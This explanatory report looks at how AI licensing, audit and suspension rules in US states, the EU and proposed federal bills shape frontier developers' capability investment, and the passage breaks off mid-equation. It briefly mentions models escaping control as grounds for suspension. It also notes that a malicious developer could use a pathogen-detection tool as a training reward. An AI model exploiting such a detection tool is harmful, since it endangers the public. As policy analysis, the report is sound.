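# How licensing and compliance obligations affect investment in frontier AI capabilities

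## The obligations and the decision to invest

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train them, and the largest spend billions of dollars a year doing so. Since 2025, American states and the European Union have begun to place legal obligations on these developers. Depending on the jurisdiction, a developer must register with an agency, publish its plan for managing severe risks, report accidents or hire an outside auditor. Some members of Congress want the federal government to be able to halt a model.

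These obligations affect capability investment, the money developers put into compute, research and staff to make models more capable. Compliance costs money and can take time, so a developer has a reason to invest less. But an obligation can also hold back a rival or make a model easier to sell. The net effect on investment depends a lot on the kind of obligation.

### From registration to emergency suspension

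The obligations can be roughly ranked by how much control they give a public authority over a model, with registration giving the least. Before it trains or releases a model in the territory, the developer files its name, owners and contact details and pays a fee. It renews the filing every year or two. A published safety framework takes more work. The developer writes down how it will recognize a dangerous capability, what it will do then, and how it protects the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone with a copy could run). It must follow the framework for as long as it has frontier models, and the laws usually also require a shorter report at each release. Incident reports are required only after something has gone wrong, and are due within hours or days.

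In an audit, an outsider checks, normally once a year, whether the developer followed its own framework. A developer that followed a weak framework can therefore pass. In certification, an authorized body judges whether the developer or the model meets a standard, so it can find the safeguards inadequate even if the developer applied them faithfully. Certification may be voluntary, but it becomes a license once a developer can't go ahead without it.

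A developer seeks a release license after it has paid to train the model, much as a drug company seeks approval after running its trials. It seeks a training license before its largest expenses. Emergency suspension ranks highest because an authority can use it at any point, whether the model is still in training or already has millions of customers. In ordinary times, though, it burdens developers less than licensing does, because every model would need a license, while most developers would never receive a suspension order.

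### The state laws and the European rules

Of the three American state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties. They must publish a framework and send the state a summary of risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are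 in imminent danger. Outside evaluation is optional, but large developers must disclose the extent to which they used it.

New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the incident deadline to 72 hours and adds registration. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. Although this rule applies before training, it is a registration requirement rather than a license, because the statute contains no safety test that a filer could fail. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million for a first breach of the main duties and up to $3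 million for later ones.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and postpones only the framework and the annual audit to 2028. Developers must therefore file 72-hour incident reports, and large developers must register, a year before the framework is due. Secondary sources disagree about these dates. National Law Review (2026), for example, gives 1 January 2028 for transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

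Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) found nothing like the audit requirement in California or New York law. Earlier versions of both states' bills included mandatory outside evaluation, but the final laws did not, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. More generally, CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. A duty to do what the leading developers already do can't change their investment plans much.

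In the European Union, duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and have been enforceable since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, far more than under any of the state laws.

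The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before enforcement began. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirmed that it postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which are in a separate part of the Act. According to CSIS, the European regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any state law, but the Act does not mandate third-party evaluation.

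### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold for models and sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, while a very large one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion. Security and evaluation count as development spending, so a company's safety work also moves it toward the spending thresholds.

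Large developers would register, publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large ones would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to set out corrective actions, and the assessor would have seven more to say whether they are adequate.

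This comes close to certification, but the assessor has no veto. The bill's penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover failing to retain an assessor, refusing it access, or failing to respond and publish. They don't cover receiving an adverse opinion, although the Under Secretary's rules could still require some corrective action. Assessors would probably err on the side of criticism, because they can lose their licenses if a model they verified proves to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

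The Secretary of Commerce has the main power to halt a model. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Based on a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any later model that the developer trains in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer could lose the use of a successor as well. A developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could go to prison.

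None of this is law, and the bill is changing. Trahan is reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The version they introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists all three state laws among its targets. An outline Trahan released on 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, but there was no full text as of 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). So developers don't yet know whether federal duties would replace the state ones or add to them.

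### Anthropic's draft, the kill switch and the missing licenses

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated in Congress. The policy framework behind the draft covers companies that develop very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and review each company regularly. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it poses a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The biggest difference from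 the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is that the Act lets the Secretary act first and has a court review the final order afterwards.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill covers systems with more than $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in prior-year revenue, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu and a Republican co-sponsor introduced it on 23 July, after CSIS had concluded, in an analysis that ran through June 2026, that kill-switch provisions were losing support.

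| Obligation | In force | Enacted, starting later | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | | New York and Illinois, 1 Jan 2027 | FRONTIER Act |
| Published safety framework | California; EU | New York, 1 Jan 2027; Illinois, 1 Jan 2028 | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft |
| Incident reporting | California; EU | New York and Illinois, 1 Jan 2027 | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft; AI Kill Switch Act |
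| Audit | | Illinois, 1 Jan 2028 | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft (regular outside review) |
| Certification | | | FRONTIER Act (assessors, without a veto) |
| License before release | | | |
| License before training | | | |
| Emergency suspension | EU (corrective measures) | | FRONTIER Act; Anthropic's draft (through a judge); AI Kill Switch Act |

The two license rows are empty. CSIS recalled that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. The White House briefly considered mandatory review before release in the spring of 2026, but the executive order issued in June made review voluntary. The closest thing to a license so far is an export order from the same month, which cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

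### A formula for the investment decision

A simple model helps to keep the effects of all these rules apart. A developer chooses its capability spending K to maximize

p · e^(−rT) · R(K) − K − C

Here p is the chance that the developer gets permission to sell the model and keeps it. T is the delay in years before it can sell. The model loses value at rate r, mostly because rivals release better ones, so e^(−rT) is the share of its value left after the delay. R(K) is the revenue that a model built with spending K would earn without delay. It rises with K, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. C is the compliance cost.

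If a model loses half its value every year, so that r is about 0.69, a 45-day suspension at launch costs it about 8 percent of its revenue. If a 90-day final order follows, the total loss is about 23 percent.

The developer keeps adding to K until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar:

p · e^(−rT) · R′(K) = 1

R′(K) is the extra revenue from one more dollar of spending. C does not appear in this condition, so it affects only whether the whole sum is above zero, and therefore whether the firm enters at all.

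Suppose, for illustration, that revenue is R(K) = 20√K, in billions of dollars. Without regulation, the best K is 100, which gives revenue of 200 and profit of 100. A fixed compliance cost of $50 million leaves the best K at 100. So does a cost of $99 billion, because the developer still makes $1 billion by going ahead. At $101 billion, it would lose money, so it stays out and K drops to zero.

By contrast, suppose a rule's paperwork is free but the rule brings a 10 percent chance of refusal and a three-month delay. With the same r, p · e^(−rT) falls to about 0.76, and the best K falls from 100 to 57. If certification made customers willing to pay 10 percent more for any given model, the best K would rise from 100 to 121.

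The size of these changes depends on how quickly returns diminish. If revenue is proportional to K^α, the best K is proportional to (p · e^(−rT))^(1/(1−α)). A 10 percent fall in p · e^(−rT) then cuts K by 19 percent when α is 0.5 and by 41 percent when α is 0.8. Nobody outside the companies knows α with any confidence, so the formula is much more reliable for the direction of an effect than for its size.

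Most duties now in law (registration, frameworks, incident reports, audits) affect investment mainly through C, while licenses and suspensions affect it through p and T. This difference is the main reason to expect investment to respond very differently to obligations in the upper half of the scale than to those in the lower half.

The effect of a license also depends on whether it is required before training or before release. The formula applies when the developer spends K before learning whether the license is granted, as with a license before release. If the license is required before training, a refused developer saves most of K. The formula then becomes p · (e^(−rT) · R(K) − K) − C, and p no longer affects the best K. The risk of refusal therefore reduces the number of projects that go ahead but not the size of approved projects, which the delay still limits.

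C is not always fixed, either. If testing costs rise with the size of the model, part of C behaves like a tax on K. If a company can't raise more money, each dollar spent on compliance comes out of research. A developer just below a size threshold may also hold back its spending to stay below it.

### How much developers spend

Anthropic had roughly $895 billion of commitments at 30 September 2026, about 90 times the $10 billion over three years that helps define the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The bill's ordinary maximum penalty is $1 million a day. At that rate, a single violation lasting a full year would cost $365 million, or 0.04 percent of those commitments.

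The comparison slightly overstates the developers' spending, because commitments are promises to pay in future years. Commitments also differ from K, because the same chips can train the next model or serve customers of the current one, and only the first use is capability investment. To the extent that the contracts are binding, developers will spend the money whatever Congress does in 2027. A new rule can affect only the decisions that are still open, so even a strong effect on investment might take years to appear in the totals.

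Obligations can also change how investment is divided without reducing the total, which is the sum of K over every developer. A rule that keeps out a newcomer and sends its customers to an established company may leave the total unchanged or even raise it. A developer gains little by moving its laboratory to another country, because the EU's duties apply to companies that sell in the EU and New York's apply to any frontier model that operates in the state. It can avoid those duties by withholding the product, but that shifts sales more than research. Money can also move between kinds of research. The 10^26 threshold counts the compute used to train and fine-tune a model but not the compute used to run it, so a developer near the threshold has some reason to seek gains from longer computation when the model is used.

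## What compliance costs beside what developers spend

Much of a developer's compliance cost is staff time. Researchers and engineers test each model for dangerous abilities. Lawyers work out what each jurisdiction requires and what the company may redact. Other employees write the safety framework and release reports, keep records and answer regulators. The developer also pays outside evaluators and auditors, buys computing power for the tests, and protects the model's weights from theft.

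An audit costs more than the auditor's fee. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) explained in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that senior managers negotiate the terms, employees sit for interviews and lawyers monitor what the reviewers see. Fees rise with the hours worked, so a company with scattered records pays more. Some of these costs stay the same however narrow the review is, so they are a heavier burden for a small company.

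The audit that Illinois requires from 2028 covers the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel for employees. Developers must give monthly updates to each employee who files a report and quarterly summaries to directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

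The price of an audit will depend on its depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company instead of relying on its statements. The top two aren't yet feasible, but would eventually let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

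The budget of AVERI, the nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded to promote such audits, gives a rough idea of what expert staff cost. AVERI wants $13 million to pay for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, ten auditors working for six months would cost about $2.3 million. AVERI doesn't plan to sell audits widely, and a commercial firm might charge a good deal more.

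### What the law adds to existing practice

Developers did some of this work before any law required it. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by May 2025, and Anthropic already held an outside certificate for its information security. New York also lets developers meet its transparency report requirement by including the necessary information in the system card or model card they publish with a model, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

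The extra cost of such a law is therefore much smaller than the full cost of a safety program, but it isn't zero. A company can no longer drop a previously voluntary practice when money is short or a rival is ahead. It also needs lawyers to confirm that a document it once wrote for the public meets the statute, and it faces penalties if the document doesn't.

Overlap between laws cuts the extra cost further. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's defense of the draft California bill, argued that a company already complying with similar bills in New York and Michigan would pay little more to comply in California. This is plausible for the cost of complying with a third law, but the company must still pay to comply with the first. Differences between the laws, such as their deadlines for reporting incidents, also add some cost.

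The EU probably adds the most to compliance costs. Its Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets a standard for managing risk that goes far beyond industry practice, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Code states that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, but the Code gives no estimate of the cost.

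### The estimates and how their authors made them

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), is now three years old. It covers the strictest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation, a draft from the European Parliament. The Future Society, a nonprofit, combined public data, interviews and compliance costs from other regulated industries. It counted only the work that the draft would add.

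For a model trained with 10^24 operations, The Future Society assumed five extra full-time staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, at a cost of about €362,500. Outside evaluation added about €101,000, and documentation and a quality management system added €360,000. For a model of 10^26 operations, the same three items came to about €1.4 million. The Future Society put total investment at €61 million for the smaller model and €2 billion for the larger, so compliance was 1.34 percent of investment for the smaller and 0.07 percent for the larger. It called the costs negligible and recommended stricter rules than the negotiators were considering.

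Two choices in the estimate make compliance look like a smaller share of investment. The estimate leaves out the cost of protecting model weights, although the draft required cybersecurity. It also counts the full purchase price of the chips toward one model, even though the developer can use them again. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were assigned to the larger model, compliance would be about 0.26 percent of the investment, which is nearly four times the published figure but still small.

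Some estimates put the percentage much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost some systems and models up to €400,000, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. These figures can be correct for small projects but are little guide to frontier ones, because €400,000 is 17 percent of a €2.4 million project and 0.02 percent of a €2 billion one.

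Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute suspected that official estimates of compliance costs were too low. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with three rules. Two were California privacy rules covering many kinds of business. The third was a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

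| First-year hours per company | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | up to 360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude); 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that official projections may be too optimistic, but the evidence for this is weak. ChatGPT's estimates were below the official figures for two of the three rules, and Claude's estimate for the federal rule was three times Grok's. Nobody compared these estimates with the hours that real companies worked. The models' estimates of the California rules' costs in later years were all higher than the state's, which is reasonable, since rules usually need continuing work. Official figures do deserve suspicion. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability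 Office, Congress's auditor, which found that one federal estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) used a similar method on the RAISE bill. The language models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $500 an hour, even the highest first-year estimate comes to $1.4 million. The final version probably takes fewer hours, because that draft still required outside audits and New York has since brought the law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

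### The same bill for a large and a small developer

Suppose compliance costs a developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. This figure is illustrative, and deliberately far above the estimates for single laws. It would cover roughly the following:

| Item | Assumed yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 25 staff for evaluations, security and documentation, at AVERI's cost per person | $11.6 million |
| Outside audit by ten people for six months | $2.3 million |
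| 3,000 hours of legal work at $1,000 an hour | $3 million |
| Computing power for tests and extra security for model weights | $3 million |
| Total | about $20 million |

A $20 million compliance bill would be 0.04 percent of spending for a developer that spends $50 billion a year, and 10 percent for one that spends $200 million. To reach 1 percent of the larger company's spending, the bill would have to be $500 million, enough to employ more than 1,000 people at AVERI's cost per person. Even if the estimates were 20 times too low, the cash cost would hardly matter to that company.

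For the smaller company, $20 million could fund a whole research team. Current and proposed laws mostly exempt such companies. A developer spending $200 million a year would fall below the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold and would avoid the heavier state duties unless it had large revenue. The EU's rules for the most capable models are less likely to exempt it, because they presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is in that group, regardless of its developer's revenue.

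### Costs that don't appear in the compliance budget

Money may be the wrong measure of compliance costs for a developer whose scarcest resource is skilled people. In The Future Society's figures, an internal evaluation team for the largest model costs only 0.03 percent of total investment, because nearly all of that investment goes on hardware. The same team costs 1.6 percent of what is spent on the model's own staff, a share about 50 times as large.

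Salaries may understate the cost of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, define the opportunity cost of a rule as the return that a company's resources would have earned in their best use, minus what they earn in compliance. They argue that this cost can eventually exceed the direct cost because growth compounds. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion on training and assigns a researcher to write reports. If the researcher could have found a way to cut training costs by 1 percent, the developer would lose $500 million.

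Companies can hire most compliance staff without drawing on their research groups. Three of the five people on The Future Society's evaluation team, for example, are operations and legal officers. The specialists who test for dangerous abilities are harder to replace, and outside auditors need the same skills. Homewood and colleagues rated evaluation firms such as METR highly for their knowledge of frontier AI but found that they had limited capacity, while the big accounting firms had more capacity but less knowledge of frontier AI. Until more people train for this work, a law that requires audits will raise these specialists' pay and draw some of them away from the developers.

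Costs also recur with each release. Brundage and colleagues recommend new reviews after major releases and continuous automated monitoring in between, because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A company that released a model every month would pay about €17 million a year, using The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million per model. A large developer can easily afford that, but it might drop a specialized version that it expects to earn only €1 million, or combine several improvements into one release.

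The compliance cost per model could also grow. The Future Society assumed that testing takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training compute, while hardware costs rise tenfold. That assumption is a large part of why the estimated burden shrinks relative to investment as models get larger. If testing costs grew in proportion to compute, internal evaluation of the largest model would cost about €36 million, or 1.8 percent of the investment, instead of 0.03 percent. There is little evidence for either assumption.

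A developer may also have to give up some capability to meet a safety standard. For example, removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse would also make the model less useful to security firms that test their clients' defenses.

This loss would not appear in any compliance budget, but it lowers the model's revenue, R(K), at every level of spending. With the earlier revenue curve of 20√K, losing 1 percent of revenue cuts the best K from $100 billion to about $98 billion, whereas a fixed cost leaves it unchanged. A safety standard that makes a product slightly worse can therefore reduce investment more than a large amount of paperwork does.

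Removing cyberattack material might cost the developer even less than that, since most customers don't buy a model to attack computers. Developers that keep their weights private can more cheaply leave the capability in the model and block dangerous requests with filters and monitoring, which Rinehart says leading companies are building. These controls give less protection once anyone can download the weights and run the model without them.

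### Using AI to comply

AI may cut the direct costs of compliance if the rules stay the same. O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argue that AI agents will be able to do a growing share of the compliance work people do on computers. Agents could attack a model to find its weaknesses, run safety tests, watch for incidents, draft transparency reports and track changes in the law. Some frontier developers already automate part of the testing.

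They propose writing this into law through an "automatability trigger", which would delay a rule until software can handle most of the compliance work. Their example is a rule against exporting models that would help an untrained person make a pathogen. It would take effect only after the Commerce Secretary found a tool that could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1 percent, for no more than $10,000 per test. The tool would also have to be available on fair terms to every company subject to the rule. This would help small developers most because it caps the cost of compliance, whereas a revenue threshold only determines which companies pay it.

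Some compliance costs would remain even with automation. An AI agent can't guard a data center, and some tests need human participants. Software also can't shorten a waiting period, so a law that made developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights would still delay them by six months. Legal scholar Paul Ohm expects automation to bring compliance costs close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of them to remain.

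The trigger also has a serious weakness, because the dangerous capability may arrive before the tool that can detect it, and the law would then not be in effect when the public needed it. A malicious developer could also use the detection tool to train a model to make pathogens, rewarding the model whenever the tool judged it dangerous. The savings also depend on the rules staying the same. Once tests are cheap, regulators may ask for many more of them, and the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues want would be hard to do without cheap tests.

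### What national research data can tell us

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper published by the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) ask how much of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States comes from regulation. They measure the gap in research intensity, the share of GDP spent on research and development. In 2023 the EU's research intensity was 1.40 percentage points lower than that of the United States.

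Their method, a decomposition, starts with a regression on data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023. The regression estimates how research intensity varies with each of six factors when the others stay the same. In its usual form, the method then calculates each factor's share of the gap as

share = b · (X_US − X_EU) / (Y_US − Y_EU)

Here b is the factor's estimated effect, X is its average level in each economy, and Y is research intensity. Suppose each extra point of high-tech industry is associated with 0.04 more points of research intensity, and the United States has ten more points of high-tech industry. Industry mix then explains 0.4 points of a one-point gap in research intensity, or 40 percent.

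Regulatory stringency accounted for 1.7 percent of the gap, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 percent, so its effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51 percent, industry composition for 48 percent and public research spending for 34 percent. The shares of all six factors add up to about 155 percent, which Tomić and Dragičević attribute to overlap between the factors. The figures are therefore better read as a ranking than as separate portions of the gap.

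The low figure for regulation may also leave out indirect effects. If strict rules discourage high-tech companies from setting up in Europe, the decomposition counts the loss under industry composition. If the rules deter investors, the loss may show up under venture capital. The estimate captures only the effect of regulation that remains with those factors held constant.

The result is even weaker as evidence about frontier AI. The regression measures regulation with a general OECD index of product-market rules, which doesn't separately measure audits or model evaluations. The data end in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act. The paper also finds that EU applications for AI patents grew faster than American ones around 2021, but the European Commission only proposed the Act that year, and the duties on general-purpose models didn't apply until four years later.

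Comparing research intensity in the EU and the United States could even give the wrong sign for the effect of EU regulation. The EU's duties apply to American developers that sell there. If those duties made the developers cut their research at home, American research intensity would fall and the gap would narrow, so European regulation would seem to have helped Europe catch up.

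## Delay and uncertainty about approval

A short delay can cost a frontier developer more than years of compliance work, because a new model earns most of its money before rivals release something as good. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a month for the six months it leads its market, then $200 million a month for one more year after rivals overtake it. If the developer releases it on time, it earns $8.4 billion in total.

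### What a late release costs

Suppose a regulator must review the model before release, while rivals keep to their own schedules. Each month of review removes a month at the peak rate, because rivals still catch up on the same date.

| Length of review | Revenue lost | Share of revenue lost | Profit if the model cost $5 billion | Best K on the earlier curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | $3.4 billion | $100 billion |
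| Two weeks | $0.5 billion | 6% | $2.9 billion | $88 billion |
| Two months | $2 billion | 24% | $1.4 billion | $58 billion |
| Four months | $4 billion | 48% | –$0.6 billion | $27 billion |

The last column uses the earlier revenue curve of 20√K and assumes that the developer knows how long the review will take before deciding what to spend. Even the two-week review costs about as much as 25 years of the $20 million annual compliance bill. The 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models lasted 18 days, slightly longer than that review.

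The earlier formula gives a smaller loss, 21 percent for a four-month delay if a model loses half its value every year, because it assumes a steady decline, whereas here the lead ends suddenly. The decline for real models is probably somewhere in between, since customers take time to switch.

A developer can avoid some of the loss from a delay. It can keep selling its previous model during the review and use the new one for its own research, unless the authority also forbids internal use. If the review runs alongside the developer's own tests, a two-month review might delay the release by only two weeks. If the rule delays every rival by the same amount, the leading developer stays ahead.

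A review of unknown length is harder to plan for than one of known length. A developer that knows the review will take two months can plan its hiring, marketing and server capacity around the end date. If the review could take anywhere from two weeks to four months, the developer must either pay for servers that may sit idle or risk having too few when it gets permission.

### The value of waiting

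A developer that doesn't know whether it will get a license can also postpone the spending. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out the theory of spending that a company can't undo but can put off. A company that spends now gives up the chance to decide later with better information. Because that chance has value, a project must do more than cover its costs to justify spending now. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already found in simulations that the chance to wait can be valuable enough to overturn the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs.

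Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a model today and can't recover any of it. In a year it will learn whether the government will license such models, and it thinks the chance is 50 percent. A licensed model would bring in $24 billion. Without a license, the developer could use the model only in-house, where it would be worth $2 billion. The expected profit from spending today is

0.5 × 24 + 0.5 × 2 − 10 = $3 billion

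If the developer waits, it spends the $10 billion only if licenses are available. Suppose that the year's delay lowers the value of a licensed model from $24 billion to $20 billion. Ignoring interest, the expected profit from waiting is

0.5 × (20 − 10) = $5 billion

The developer should therefore wait, even though the project is profitable today.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated the general rule that a company should invest only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. In the example, waiting saves the developer $8 billion if the government refuses licenses, so the information is worth $4 billion on average. Waiting costs the developer $4 billion in revenue if the government grants them, or $2 billion on average.

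The answer changes if models lose value faster. If a year's delay halves the value of the licensed model to $12 billion, waiting costs $6 billion on average and the expected profit from waiting falls to $1 billion, so the developer should spend today. The two choices are equally good when a year's delay removes a third of the value. If the model loses half its value in a year, waiting is more profitable only when the chance of refusal exceeds 60 percent.

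Uncertainty about licenses should hold back investment in frontier AI less than investment in, say, a new chemical plant, because neither of a frontier developer's main expenses fits the theory perfectly. The developer can't recover the cost of a training run, but the resulting model loses value so quickly that waiting is expensive. A data center keeps its value longer, but if the government refuses a license, the developer can use the chips to serve existing customers or rent them out.

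### Spending sooner because of a rule or a rival

An upcoming rule can even make developers spend sooner. Suppose a license requirement with a four-month review starts on 1 January and exempts models already on sale. A developer plans to release its model on 1 February. If it keeps to that plan, it can't sell until June and loses four months at the peak, or $4 billion. If it finishes a month early, it avoids the loss and gains another month in the lead, so it would pay up to $5 billion for extra computing power and staff to meet the deadline. It might also shorten its safety testing.

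Much of this spending would have happened anyway a few months later. Investment would look high before the rule and low after it, so comparing the two periods would exaggerate the rule's lasting effect. The rush also depends on the exemption for older models and the burden of the new rule. New York's registration duty gives developers little reason to hurry, because they can meet it with a filing and a fee.

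Rivalry can have a similar effect. In the example of the $10 billion model, suppose a rival spends today while the developer waits. By next year the rival has most of the customers, and the developer's licensed model would bring in only $8 billion, less than it costs, so waiting is worth nothing. If the original $24 billion already allowed for competition, spending today is still worth $3 billion. Both companies might earn more if both waited, but neither can count on the other to do so.

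### When a clear rule raises investment

If Congress promised today to license every developer that completes $1 billion of tests, the developer that preferred to wait would invest at once, because spending now would bring a certain profit of $13 billion. The rule would raise investment this year even though it added to the developer's costs.

Most of that gain comes from the promise of a license. Clarity alone has a smaller effect and can raise or lower investment. Suppose that the government will still refuse half of all developers but tells each one its decision today. If all of them had been waiting, the approved half start a year earlier and investment rises. If all of them had been spending despite the uncertainty, as they would if models lost half their value in a year, the refused half stop and investment falls.

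Medical devices offer some evidence on how much clear rules speed up approval. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2016) found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took 34 percent longer, or 7.2 months, to approve the first high-risk device of its kind than to approve later ones. Technical novelty explained little of the difference. Stern estimated that such a delay costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing the device to market. Once the FDA published formal guidance for a type of device, approval times fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Part of that fall might have happened without the guidance, since the FDA may write guidance only once it understands a type of device well.

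FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that Stern contrasted medical devices with drugs, which are more uniform and have been regulated for decades. Frontier models are more like devices in this respect. Each new model may have abilities that no regulator has tested, so its developer could face the same delay as a first applicant.

Food and farming offer more direct evidence on investment. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* describes research finding that approval times of more than six years for genetically modified crops led companies to suspend further investment. Agencies that decided consistently and on time didn't create undue uncertainty. The same paper puts the average return on novel foods at 21.3 percent when authorization takes 12 to 18 months, within the 15 to 25 percent that companies typically aim for. Companies can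 therefore tolerate a wait of a year or more when they can plan for it and the product will sell for many years.

### New drugs after 1962

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), the most famous study of approval rules, examines a 1962 change to American drug law. Before then, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the agency had a limited time to object. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials and removed the time limit. The study counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

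To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

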